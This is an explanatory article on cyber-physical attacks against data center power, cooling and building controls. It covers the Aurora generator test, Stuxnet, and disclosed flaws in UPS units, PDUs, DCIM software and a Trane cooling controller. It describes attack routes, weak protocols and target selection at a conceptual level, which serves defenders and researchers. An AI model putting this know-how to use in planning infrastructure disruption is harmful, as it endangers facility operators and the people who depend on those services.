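# Cyber-physical attacks on data center power, cooling and building management systems

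## How a data center's power, cooling and building controls work

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and supplies them with power and cooling. The largest, run by cloud companies, can draw 100 megawatts or more, while a smaller company's own site typically draws 1 to 20 megawatts, according to *Data Center Power*, an overview from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the cooling has to run whenever the servers do. A data center's facility equipment includes its power, cooling, fire and building systems, but not its servers.

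Much of that equipment now contains a small computer and has a network connection. Engineers call these computers and networks operational technology (OT) because they monitor or control physical machinery, whereas information technology processes information. A cyber-physical attack on a data center is an intrusion into this OT that aims to cause a physical result, such as opening a breaker, stopping a pump or heating a room. The intruder doesn't need to read any files on the servers. The amount of harm depends on which machine the intruder reaches and how the machines around it respond.

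### From the grid to the rack

Electricity typically enters a large data center at 13.8 kilovolts, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on the power swings of AI training. An on-site substation lowers the voltage and feeds the switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power around the site and cut off faulty sections. The supply splits at about 480 volts. In the layout described in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), one branch powers the cooling system and another powers the computers.

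The computers' branch runs through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores energy, usually in batteries, and carries the load after a power failure until generators start. A power distribution unit (PDU) then splits the supply into circuits, each with its own breaker, that feed the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Smaller PDUs sit inside the racks, and many have outlets that staff can switch remotely. Further converters lower the voltage to about one volt at the processor.

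When an automatic transfer switch detects a grid failure, it signals the diesel generator to start. According to *Know the electrical, power components in a data center*, an article by an engineer at the design firm WSP in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, the generator takes 5 to 10 seconds to reach stable output, and the switch then moves the load to it in 50 to 200 milliseconds. The UPS powers the load in the meantime. Designers often size its batteries for five minutes, or for at least fifteen at sites in the top two reliability tiers of the Uptime Institute, an industry body that rates data centers. Each generator's own tank typically holds about a day of fuel.

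So a grid outage alone should not stop the servers. To shut them down, an attacker would also have to disable the generators or the transfer to them, or else cut the supply further down the chain, at the UPS or the PDU, where generators can't help. In larger sites, shared switchgear acts as a central control point that detects the outage, starts several generators, synchronizes them and transfers the load, according to *data center power flow utility to server rack explained* from the training site MEP Academy.

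Cooling equipment has less protection from power disturbances than the servers do. Chiller compressors and cooling-tower fans usually run on motors connected directly to the grid, and their protection trips them when the voltage sags, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026). Meanwhile, the servers keep running on batteries and producing heat. Ride-through is the time that equipment can continue without power or cooling, and a site's ride-through without cooling can be much shorter than its battery runtime.

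### From the chip to the open air

In an air-cooled hall, fans push cool air through the servers, and air handlers pass the warm air over chilled-water coils. This works for ordinary racks. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) puts those at 7 to 10 kilowatts each and AI racks at 30 to more than 100 kilowatts. At the density of AI racks, air can't carry the heat away fast enough.

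The usual solution is direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid flows through metal plates that sit on the processors. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), which consists of pumps, a heat exchanger and controls, circulates the liquid through the racks and transfers its heat to a separate loop of facility water. Lower-powered parts in the same servers still rely on air cooling, so a liquid-cooled hall generally needs both systems to work.

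The facility water then has to lose its heat outdoors. A chiller, a large refrigerating machine, can cool the water below the outdoor temperature, and a cooling tower releases the chiller's waste heat using fans and evaporation. A dry cooler releases heat without evaporation, as a car radiator does. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses three loops in a row: a water and glycol mixture that runs through the cabinets, a warm-water loop, and a tower loop that releases between 8 and 28 megawatts of heat depending on the computing load.

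Frontier's cooling path has no chiller, and other sites could also do without one. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated cooling plants in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. In every zone, cooling towers alone suffice for at least 99.5% of the year if racks accept water at 33 °C, and dry coolers alone do if racks accept it at 49 °C. This changes an attacker's target, because stopping the compressors can disable a chilled-water hall, while a warm-water hall depends on its pumps and fans.

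### Setpoints, alarms and interlocks

All of these machines run on control loops. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor corrects the difference. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives a range of milliseconds to minutes for one cycle of a loop. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps and fans. It can usually keep operating if the central computers fail.

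The building management system (BMS) sits above the PLCs and gives staff central control and monitoring of cooling, ventilation and other building services. Data center infrastructure management (DCIM) software gathers data from power, cooling and rack equipment and can often send commands too. A white paper on ITPro's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems* page warns that such management software often connects to corporate networks, mobile devices and outside cloud services. A login at this level therefore gives access to more equipment than a login to one PLC, and it is closer to the internet.

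A setpoint is the value that a controller tries to hold. Changing setpoints is routine, so a harmful change is easy to mistake for a legitimate one. NIST gives the example of an operator who accidentally types 100 instead of 10. An alarm tells people that a measurement has crossed a threshold, but it does not control equipment, and it fails if an intruder alters the threshold or falsifies the reading. An interlock blocks or stops an unsafe operation regardless of what the supervisory software commands, for example by shutting off a compressor when its pressure gets too high.

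How well an interlock resists an attack depends on how it is built. A pressure switch wired directly to a motor has no software for an intruder to rewrite, but if the interlock exists only as code in the PLC that controls the equipment, anyone who can reprogram that PLC can change it. NIST notes a similar trend in refineries and chemical plants, where engineers traditionally kept formal safety systems separate from ordinary controls but some vendors now combine both in one device.

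### Why the equipment obeys strangers

Controllers exchange readings and commands through common protocols, chiefly BACnet in buildings and Modbus in industrial and electrical equipment. A BACnet device presents its data as objects, such as a temperature input, whose properties other devices can read and often write. A device changes a setpoint by sending an ordinary write request. Manzella and Hastings (2026) explain in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* that BACnet lacks good authentication, meaning proof of who sent a message, so any device on the network can read and write these values and issue commands.

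BACnet's age explains much of this. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, formed the BACnet committee in 1987 and published the standard in 1995. At the time, building controls were almost always physically separate from office networks, and people generally thought a heating system was an unlikely target, according to ASHRAE's *Managed BACnet Guidance* (2025). In 1999 the committee defined a way to run BACnet over IP, the protocol used by office networks and the internet. Owners began connecting their buildings for remote monitoring, and some devices ended up on the internet by accident.

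Modbus went through a similar change. On the older serial cable, only the master device could start an exchange, but on Ethernet any device can send a command, as oneM2M's *Introduction to Modbus* points out. The two protocols can also be connected. The *modbus protocol* page from Automated Logic, a maker of building controls, advertises a gateway that lets the BMS change setpoints and command operations on Modbus equipment. Someone who takes over that BMS can send the same commands.

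Secure versions of both protocols exist, but Manzella and Hastings report that operators rarely deploy the secure version of BACnet. With the common versions, the main safeguard is the network's layout, which determines whether a command can reach the equipment. The equipment's own limits still apply to any command that does.

### What an attack requires, and what it can do

An attacker needs a route to the equipment, authority to command it, and a physical effect that protections and staff do not stop in time. The route may be a vendor's remote connection, a compromised office computer or a controller exposed to the internet. Where equipment uses plain BACnet or Modbus, an attacker who can reach it needs little else to command it. Issuing commands from a UPS management page or a BMS workstation requires a password or a flaw that bypasses it.

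Whether an intruder could cause a physical effect is the question that reports of break-ins most often leave open. In 2013 an Iranian computer security company gained remote access to a computer that controlled the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York. The company could view water levels and the status of the sluice gate, but it could not move the gate because, according to NIST, someone had disconnected the gate's control for maintenance. The speed of the effect also matters. A breaker opens at once, but a hall with a wrong temperature setpoint warms gradually, and an operator who notices can switch the equipment to manual and undo the change.

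The harm can take three forms, and a claim that an attack could "take down" a data center often blurs them:

- An interruption means that computing stops while power or cooling is missing and can resume once it returns.
- A forced shutdown means that protective devices or staff turn equipment off to save it. Nothing has broken, but people must find the cause, make sure the controls are trustworthy and restart everything in order.
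- Lasting damage means that someone has to repair or replace hardware.

The same loss of cooling can make some processors shut down to protect themselves while others keep running with errors, reboot continually or fail permanently, according to NIST. Damaged facility equipment can take a long time to repair or replace. Average lead times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). Attackers have done lasting damage outside data centers. In 2014, intruders disrupted the controls of a German steel mill so badly that staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused what NIST's account calls "massive" damage.

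### Spare equipment and shared causes

Data centers already expect machines to fail, and they install spares. Engineers write N for the number of units a load needs. Take a hall whose servers draw 2 megawatts, with UPS units of 1 megawatt each, so that N is two:

| Arrangement | Units installed | What the hall survives |
|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | No failures |
| N+1 | 3 | Loss of any one unit |
| 2N | 4, in two separate systems | Loss of one whole system |
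| 2(N+1) | 6, in two separate systems | Loss of one whole system plus one more unit |

As a hypothetical example, suppose a hall needs two units, and each unit is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others. With no spare, the hall is short of power whenever either unit is down, which is 1 − 0.99², or about 2% of the time. Adding a third unit cuts this more than sixtyfold, to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% of the time, because at least two units must then be down at once.

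This calculation assumes that the units fail independently. If one controller commands all three units and fails in a way that stops them all 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about 0.13%, and the controller accounts for most of it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An attacker who takes over the controller doesn't have to wait for it to fail, and can send all three units the same command at once. NIST warns, in its discussion of large supervisory control systems, that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

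A 2N design helps more if its two sides are truly separate. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Data center design considerations* describes generators in an "A" group and a "B" group, each with its own switchgear to start the generators and combine their output. An intruder would have to defeat both groups, but a single break-in may be enough if both sets of switchgear run the same software with the same flaw, share a password or are controlled by the same BMS. The electrical drawings will not show these shared weaknesses, because they show cables and breakers, not who can log in.

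### What AI halls change

AI halls use accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for training and running AI models. Racks of accelerators draw far more power than ordinary racks. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of up to 130 kilowatts per rack for the next generation of AI data centers and longer-term projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts. A 2-megawatt block that could feed 250 ordinary racks at 8 kilowatts each could feed only 15 at 130 kilowatts. One rack's power supply or one CDU can therefore support a lot of computing, and chips at this density heat up quickly once the coolant stops.

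The industry is also moving its power chain to 800-volt direct current to reduce the current each rack needs. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 1-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes on today's usual 48-volt supply but 1,250 at 800 volts. Song and colleagues also expect solid-state transformers to replace conventional ones, which are iron and copper with no program to attack. A solid-state transformer is a bank of electronic converters under active control, so defenders would have another device to secure.

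Some designs also replace the central UPS with batteries in every rack. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a potential energy saving of about 10% in the power chain from this change. No single UPS can then cut power to the whole hall, but hundreds of battery units running identical software could still share the same flaw.

During AI training, thousands of accelerators calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power draw rises and falls together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that these swings can reinforce one another across devices, although batteries and other storage can soften them. According to *EasyRider*, conventional UPS systems are not designed to smooth swings that last several seconds. The software that schedules training jobs therefore directly affects the electrical load, and someone who controls those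 jobs can change the load by megawatts without touching a facility controller.

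## The Aurora test: destroying a generator through its controls

On March 4, 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy site, wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands to the circuit breaker that connected it to the grid. The test was a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) project. People have called this kind of damage "Aurora" since then. The test remains the best-known demonstration that commands alone can do lasting damage to power equipment. It matters for data centers because they own generators and large motors.

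### What broke, and what became public

The generator weighed 27 tons, according to Waltman's *Aurora*, an article on the public-records site MuckRock. GE Digital Energy, which makes protective equipment for generators, rates it at 3.8 megavolt-amperes, more than enough to power a 2-megawatt server hall. The laboratory had already damaged a small motor in the same way in 2006, according to *18 years later* (2025), an article by the control-system specialist Joe Weiss in Control Global. The full-scale test then took almost a year to plan. In internal reports that Peterson (2014) found in the released files, DHS officials called it a "large scale validation test of a significant control systems vulnerability" and estimated its cost at $2.8 million.

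DHS acknowledged to CNN (2007) that the test involved controlled hacking into a replica of a power plant's control system. The engineers made the breaker disconnect the generator and reconnect it out of step with the grid more than a dozen times. *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) describes visible jolts, pieces flying off the coupling between engine and generator, and finally white smoke. Instruments recorded torque (twisting force) of up to five times normal. Weiss reports damage to 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders. The laboratory sold the engine for scrap, and monitors on the surrounding grid registered no noticeable effect.

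Accounts differ on whether the test team disabled the synchronism check, which stops a breaker from closing when its two sides are out of step. Zeller writes that the team switched it off as part of the simulated attack. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, a 2013 article that Weiss co-wrote, says it did not. If Zeller is right, the test showed what an intruder can do after taking over the protective equipment. If not, it exposed a gap in protection that was working normally. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Zeller worked for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), which sells relays, and Weiss's co-authors worked on a program to install extra protective hardware.

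CNN broadcast the video in September 2007 and withheld some details at DHS's request. Most of the paperwork became public by accident in 2014, when Ainslie asked DHS for records on "Operation Aurora", an unrelated hacking campaign against Google and other companies, and the department sent about 840 pages on the generator test instead. Most of them are repetitive weekly reports, according to Peterson, and DHS had blacked out much of the detail on the planned fixes. Peterson still found a plan to develop and install software and hardware fixes within two to three years.

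### Why reconnecting out of step breaks a machine

Grid voltage rises and falls 60 times a second in North America, and a connected generator turns in step with it. When a breaker disconnects the generator from the grid, the generator speeds up or slows down, and its voltage begins to peak earlier or later than the grid's. Engineers express this gap as an angle, δ, where 360° is one full cycle.

If both sides have voltage V, the voltage across the open breaker is 2V sin(δ/2). When the two voltages are drawn as arrows of length V from the same point with the angle δ between them, the voltage across the breaker is the distance between the tips.

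- At 10°, it is 2V × sin 5°, or about 0.17V.
- At 120°, it is 2V × sin 60°, or about 1.73V.

When the breaker closes, this voltage drives a current through the generator, limited only by the impedance of the generator and its path to the grid. For the same impedance, the initial surge at 120° is about ten times the surge at 10°. The magnetic force pulls the rotor toward alignment with the grid, but the heavy rotor and engine can't change position instantly, so the shaft and coupling take the strain. The torque also depends on the angle and on brief distortions in the current just after closing, so it isn't exactly proportional to the current.

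Manufacturers build generators to survive a short circuit at their own terminals. By the formulas in *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from the US utilities' research institute, EPRI, the worst out-of-step closing produces up to 2.6 times the torque of such a short circuit if the grid adds almost no impedance. The torque falls to 1.3 times the short-circuit level if the grid's impedance equals the generator's, and below the short-circuit level if the grid's impedance is more than about 1.6 times the generator's. The same out-of-step closing could therefore wreck a generator at one site but only shorten the life of one elsewhere. According to an engineering standard that EPRI quotes, the most severe cases may require rewinding the stator, the fixed part of the generator, or replacing the rotor.

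### Protections and how far utilities adopted them

EPRI rates the synchronism check as the most effective protection. The check compares voltage, frequency and angle on the two sides of a breaker and typically allows it to close only if the angle difference is within a limit of 10° to 20°. Every breaker that could rejoin the generator to the grid needs the check, including those in the utility's substations, because a check on the generator's own breaker can't detect a separation farther away.

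A modern digital relay decides when a breaker may open or close, and its synchronism check is a software setting that an intruder may be able to turn off. Other safeguards are harder to reach through a network. A lockout relay keeps a breaker open until someone resets it, and EPRI notes that most lockout relays are electromechanical and therefore immune to hacking. However, a lockout relay also prevents automatic reclosing, which utilities rely on to restore a line after a brief fault. Utilities can also impose a delay before any breaker closes again, or add a second relay, with no communications link, that must also permit the closing.

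A third approach is a dedicated device that senses when a generator has separated from the grid and trips it before anyone can reconnect it. EPRI's investigators concluded that no such detection method is fully reliable. If the generator's output matches the load still connected to it, its frequency hardly changes and the device has little to detect. Making the device more sensitive risks tripping a healthy generator during an ordinary change in load.

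NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued an advisory in June 2007 and a stronger recommendation in October 2010. The recommendation required nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners to report their progress every six months until they finished, but NERC stated that failing to carry it out would not by itself be grounds for enforcement. By 2013 only two utilities were installing the dedicated devices, according to Power Magazine, although each device cost less than a few thousand dollars.

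That count is little help in estimating how many generators have other protection. Zeller argues that good security and the functions in existing relays are usually enough, and that an extra device can cause an unwanted shutdown. The utilities' progress reports would be better evidence than the number of devices sold.

### How practical is the attack?

Sceptics accept the physics but argue that an attacker needs too many things at once. Zeller's list of requirements includes knowledge of the local power system, the right load conditions, a suitable breaker, a way into the password-protected relay, and a way to avoid alerting operators. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that producing an Aurora-like effect by directly manipulating equipment is "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible". Weiss quotes and disputes this conclusion in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks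 are malware incidents*.

Weiss points to a 2016 conference demonstration by Mission Secure, an industrial security vendor. Its team had no background in grid operations, though a substation manager who knew the relay well helped design the scenarios. The team quickly took control of a modern SEL relay, locked out the operators and removed the relay's ability to trip. This weakens the argument that relays are too hard to break into. The other objections remain, because the team had physical access to the relay and no generator to damage.

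The Idaho team showed that the attack is possible, but it had a year, its own generator and the cooperation of everyone on site. An outsider would have to learn the same facts about someone else's site without being noticed, and those facts would differ from one site to the next.

### Stuxnet and the German steel mill

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, also damaged machinery through its controls. It sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. It changed the centrifuges' speed only where it found one particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives, and it replayed normal readings to the operators. Its makers therefore needed detailed knowledge of that plant. Zetter recounts that the cause of the trouble remained a mystery until researchers found a handful of malicious files on a computer. Specialists in several countries have since analyzed the code, so its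 purpose is well established. The number of centrifuges it ruined is less certain, because outside estimates of about 1,000 rest largely on how many machines Iran removed.

The attack on the German steel mill, which left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly, is much harder to assess. Germany's federal information security office reported the case in 2014 and said the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls and of the production process. It named neither the mill nor the malware. Outsiders can't tell whether the intruders meant to damage the furnace or damaged it accidentally by disrupting controls they only partly understood.

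| Case | Process knowledge needed | Public evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test | How the generator and its protections behave | Video, DHS files, engineers' papers | Whether the synchronism check was on |
| Stuxnet | Layout and mechanics of one plant | The code itself, inspectors' observations | How many centrifuges it ruined |
| German steel mill | Detailed, according to the German office | One brief official account | The site, the malware and the intent |

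Aurora is the most transferable of the three because every large machine connected directly to an alternating-current supply is subject to the same physics. Stuxnet's instructions were of little use against plants other than its target.

### Which data center machines share the weakness

Most backup generators are poor targets for an Aurora attack. A generator that runs only when disconnected from the main grid has no grid to fall out of step with, so it faces "little Aurora risk", as Zeller (2011) writes in *Myth or Reality*.

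Sites where several generators share switchgear are one exception. An engine that connects out of step with the others suffers the same kind of jolt, so the synchronism check in that switchgear deserves the same protection as one in a substation. Sites that run their generators alongside the grid, whether for tests or as a regular source of power, are the other exception. Zeller considers generators that connect to the grid through a single line the most likely targets, and a data center with its own gas turbines could easily fit that description.

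Chiller motors and large pumps are more exposed in everyday operation because they stay connected to the grid. When the power fails, a motor's magnetic field takes a short time to die away. Until it does, the spinning motor acts as a generator, and its voltage drifts out of step with the supply. *Reclosure* (Bryan, 2014), an article for a trade association of motor repairers, explains that if power returns during this time, the surge can strain the windings and shaft much as it does in a generator. Protection that trips a motor during a voltage dip helps, provided it keeps the motor off until the field has died away.

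Many pumps and fans are powered through variable-speed drives, which convert the supply to direct current before producing alternating current for the motor. This shields the motor from the grid's phase, although Zeller lists the drives among the equipment at risk. Servers also convert their supply to direct current, and they have no large shaft to twist. For most data centers, the more likely result is therefore a loss of cooling, with the servers unharmed.

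Spare chillers on the same supply may not help much, because the disturbance would reach every motor at once. The utility may also own the breaker used in the attack. In that case an attacker would not have to enter the data center's network, and the data center's main defense would be protection at its own electrical intake and motors.

### Has it already happened to a data center?

Weiss says Aurora events have damaged data center equipment. In the fullest version, Control Global's *Data centers have been damaged* (2018), Weiss describes a data center hit by several Aurora events over a number of days, all originating with the local utility. They damaged chiller motors and put one out of operation for weeks. Controller logs showed no breaker movement, but a mechanical counter on the breaker showed that it had moved.

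The mechanism is believable. A utility's automatic equipment can restore power too soon after an ordinary fault, and EPRI notes that a switching error can have the same effect as an attack. The mismatch between the log and the counter would be worth investigating, but poor logging explains it just as well as tampering does. Weiss conceded in the 2025 article that without forensic evidence, no one can know whether the reclosing was malicious or unintentional, or even whether the utility did it.

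Weiss has named neither the data center nor the utility, and neither article cites a repair report, a relay record or a statement from the owner. Other published accounts also trace back to Weiss. The event can reasonably be treated as a plausible electrical accident reported by a single source, but there is no public basis for counting it as a cyberattack.

Weiss makes a similar leap in the 2018 article about the British Airways data center outage of May 2017, when a UPS shut down and an uncontrolled restart damaged servers. Weiss argues that hacking the UPS's network card could have caused all of this, but accepts that nobody can establish whether it did. Weiss gives two other examples of real Aurora events. One is the destruction of a turbine at an Iranian power plant, which Weiss links to the Idaho test because a similar coupling failed. The other is an attempt to damage equipment during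 the December 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid. Neither is a confirmed case of an intruder destroying a machine this way. Time-stamped records from the utility's relays and an examination of the damaged motors could show whether an out-of-step reconnection happened at the data center, and access logs for the relays might show who ordered it.

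## Disclosed flaws in backup power, rack power and facility management software

Most research on facility equipment is smaller than the Aurora test. A researcher buys a device or downloads its software, looks for security flaws, and reports them to the manufacturer before publishing. Since 2022, researchers have done this with UPS units, PDUs, DCIM software and a cooling controller. They have usually shown that an outsider could take control of the product, but have rarely tested how that would affect a data center.

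Each published flaw receives an identifying CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much control it gives. It does not depend on where the device is used, so a flaw in a PDU scores the same whether the PDU powers a rack of accelerators or an advertising screen. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes advisories that list the flaws, the affected versions and the fixes.

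### TLStorm: forged firmware on a small UPS

In March 2022 Armis, which sells software for finding and monitoring connected devices, disclosed three flaws in Smart-UPS units made by APC, a subsidiary of Schneider Electric. Armis named the flaws TLStorm after TLS, the encryption that also protects web browsing.

Newer Smart-UPS models have SmartConnect, a dedicated network port that links the unit to Schneider's cloud service so that staff can manage it remotely. The unit connects at startup and reconnects whenever the connection drops. TLS is meant to let the UPS verify that the server belongs to Schneider.

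APC handled TLS with NanoSSL, a commercial library whose manual tells developers to close the connection after an error. According to Armis' *TLStorm*, APC's software ignored some errors and kept the connection open in a state the library was not designed to handle. This mistake caused two flaws. An authentication bypass let an attacker pose as Schneider's server and order an upgrade of the firmware, the built-in software that runs the UPS. A buffer overflow, in which incoming data overruns the memory set aside for it, could let an attacker run code on the device.

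A firewall that blocks incoming connections does little to stop this attack, because the UPS makes the outgoing connection. The attacker still has to impersonate Schneider's cloud service, which presumably requires some control over the network between it and the UPS.

The remaining flaw was that APC encrypted its firmware files but did not sign them. Manufacturers normally sign firmware with a secret key that never leaves the company. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to forge one. APC instead used a single key for both encryption and decryption, and every unit of a given model had the same key. Anyone who extracted it from one unit could therefore prepare firmware that every other unit of that model would accept as genuine. Armis (2022) rated the severity of this flaw at 8.9 and the two TLS flaws at 9.0 each.

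The signing flaw affected many more models than the TLS flaws because it didn't depend on the cloud. An attacker could install forged firmware over the local network on older units with a network management card, or from a USB drive on most units. On cloud-connected units, an attacker could also do this from the internet.

Armis' researchers then installed modified firmware on a Smart-UPS in their lab. Their video showed them turning the power on and off, changing the voltage and waveform of the output, and overheating the unit until it smoked, according to SC Media. The attack did lasting damage to a commercial product over a network, which goes further than most research on data center equipment. Armis describes damage to equipment plugged into the UPS only as a possibility.

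Armis's estimates of how many organizations were at risk deserve less weight. Its announcement referred to more than 20 million exposed devices, but that is how many Schneider says it has sold across a product line that includes consumer models. Armis also wrote that almost 8 in 10 companies were exposed, while its head of research, Barak Hadad, told SC Media that over half of Armis's clients used the devices. Armis sells a service that finds such devices, and its clients are not a random sample of companies.

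### How far the result applies to large UPS units

Schneider Electric's *SEVD-2022-067-02* (2022), the advisory on TLStorm, lists only Smart-UPS series as affected, and only five of those have the cloud flaws. The 1-megawatt units that feed a server hall are different machines from the Smart-UPS, and the advisory does not list Schneider's larger Galaxy line.

Whether forged firmware could burn out a large unit depends on how much of the power electronics the firmware controls directly, and on which fuses, breakers and temperature switches work independently of it. Armis' test doesn't show this for units with a different design. Schneider pointed out that its UPS units comply with safety standards and that it tests them with deliberately faulty components. Those tests are only partly reassuring, because a unit can fail without endangering anyone and still be ruined, and forged firmware might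 misuse several healthy components at once. Testing a three-phase unit of the kind used in large halls would be more informative than further argument about small ones.

The ability to switch off the output is more likely to carry over between small and large units, because they can share a network card. In an advisory on a separate set of flaws, Schneider Electric (2020) lists the Network Management Card 2 in both one-phase and three-phase models of its Smart-UPS, Symmetra and Galaxy lines. A flaw in that card could therefore affect UPSs in both office closets and server halls. An attacker who took over the card could send the UPS the same commands as its legitimate operators.

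That would interrupt computing unless a second power system with different cards carried the load, but it would not damage hardware. Armis' result also suggests a risk for halls with batteries in every rack, where hundreds of units could share one firmware key.

Large data centers may also have Smart-UPS units backing up PLCs, since SC Media mentions that the line includes backups for them. Losing one could leave a cooling controller without power during an outage, though it would not stop the servers directly. Hadad says in TechTarget's *Researchers uncover vulnerabilities in APC Smart-UPS devices* that the risk depends on how each company has set up its network and where it has placed the UPS.

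### Trellix's study of rack power and management software

Trellix, another security vendor, studied CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise DCIM software and Dataprobe's iBoot PDU, both of which data centers use to control power. Researchers Sam Quinn and Jesse Chick presented the results at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023.

They found four flaws in the CyberPower software and five in the PDU. Trellix's *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* lists them as follows:

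- PowerPanel Enterprise had two authentication bypasses, a command injection flaw and hard-coded credentials, with severities from 6.7 to 7.5.
- The iBoot PDU had two authentication bypasses, a command injection flaw, a buffer overflow that could crash it and hard-coded credentials, with severities from 6.7 to 9.8.

Command injection happens when software passes a user's text to the operating system without checking it properly, so that part of the text runs as a command. In both products this required a login, but an attacker without an account could use an authentication bypass to get past the login and then inject commands to run their own code. The scores understate the danger of this combination because each one rates a single flaw. The PDU's command injection flaw scored only 7.2, partly because it required a login that another flaw made unnecessary.

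CyberPower fixed the flaws in its software with version 2.6.9, and Dataprobe released new firmware. Trellix also advised owners to keep both products off the internet, change every password and turn off remote access through Dataprobe's cloud service.

The researchers demonstrated full control of two products. Trellix also claimed that an attacker could cause disruption for days "in dozens of compromised data centers" and could damage hardware by manipulating its power. Its article describes no test of either. It cites Uptime Institute survey data in which a quarter of outages cost more than $1 million, but those figures don't measure how likely an attack is.

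Chick was more cautious in IT Brew's *Data center products like power management systems can be ticking time bombs* (2023). Chick said PDUs usually sit on their own section of the network, so an attacker who took one over would probably be limited to cutting power or cooling to racks. Any further access would be "almost 100% dictated" by how administrators had laid out the network.

To shut down a whole data center through its PDUs, an attacker would have to find a site that uses the flawed product throughout, reach the PDUs, and switch off both power feeds to each rack. Trellix writes that customers use iBoot PDUs for digital signage, telecommunications and managing remote sites, which suggests many small installations. It also cites a 2021 count of more than 750 iBoot PDUs reachable over the internet, but some of these may be outside data centers.

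If the PDUs in AI halls had similar flaws, an attacker could cut the same amount of power by switching off far fewer of them. The 2-megawatt block described earlier could feed 250 ordinary racks or 15 AI racks. With two PDUs per rack, an attacker would have to switch off 500 PDUs to shut down the ordinary racks, but only 30 to shut down the AI racks. Access to the DCIM software could reduce the work further. Chick told IT Brew that the CyberPower flaws would let an attacker move on to a broader range of devices, because DCIM software has to communicate with the equipment it manages.

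### The "AI data center equipment" research at SANS

Claroty, which sells security products for industrial and building equipment, presented two more studies at the SANS ICS Security Summit in Orlando. The talk covered flaws in a UPS network card from Vertiv and a cooling controller from Trane. Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) calls these "AI data center equipment", though neither is specific to AI.

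The card connects Vertiv's Liebert UPS units to a network. It had an authentication bypass, which could let an attacker change settings or upgrade firmware without logging in, and a buffer overflow that could let an attacker run code. *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* describes how Claroty's researchers, who could not afford a UPS, bought a second-hand card and powered it on a bench. They first sent it a new configuration without logging in or using the bypass, and the card rejected it. When they sent the configuration again using the bypass, the card accepted it, and they logged in with a password they had chosen.

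The bench test clearly shows that the bypass works. Claroty adds that an attacker could then switch off the UPS's output and that "an entire facility could be impacted", but the bench had no UPS, so the test could not confirm either claim. If the card lets staff switch off the UPS, an intruder could probably use the same command. The wider effect would depend on the site, including how many UPS units the intruder could reach and whether a second power system would carry the load.

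CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* rates both flaws 9.8, based on how easily and completely an attacker could take over the card. CISA also scored them on a newer version of the scale, which rates harm to the flawed device separately from harm to other systems. It entered "high" for the card and "none" for other systems, so the newer score doesn't account for servers being switched off. CISA scored the buffer overflow as needing no login, but Claroty writes that it does need one, which an attacker can get through the bypass.

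Trane's Tracer SC+ controller supervises heating, ventilation and cooling equipment, and Trane (2026) lists it among its data center cooling products. Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* describes five flaws in it. The most severe, with a severity score of 8.1, was in a remote diagnostic service meant for Trane's own technicians. Anyone who knew how the service checked logins could work out the correct response and gain full control of the controller. However, the service is off by default, so the attack works only where someone has turned it on.

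A flaw with a severity of only 5.8 may matter more for cooling, because some functions of the controller's web server required no login. Those functions revealed which devices were connected to the controller and allowed communication with them. If that communication can include commands to chillers or air handlers, an intruder would not need the diagnostic service. Another flaw let anyone who could reach the web server crash the program that handles BACnet messages. After a crash, staff would lose central supervision, but chillers with their own local controllers could keep running.

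According to the summary of a SANS talk by Zaltzman, the Claroty researcher who studied the Trane controller, an attack on the controller could cause "proper meltdowns to the entire data center". That goes well beyond Claroty's write-up, which describes analysis of the controller's software but no test on a live chiller or in a heated hall. Supporting the claim would require evidence that harmful commands get past the chillers' own protections and that the hall overheats before staff take manual control. Claroty has shown a way into the cooling controls, which is serious enough to justify the update.

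### Repeated advisories for one DCIM product

Researchers have also regularly found flaws in DCIM software. CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxture IT Data Center Expert* describes six that researchers at the security company KoreLogic reported in EcoStruxure IT Data Center Expert in 2025. One, a command injection flaw, has the maximum severity of 10.0 because an attacker could run code on the server without logging in. It works only if the owner has enabled unencrypted web access, which is off by default. Some of the others required physical access or an administrator's account.

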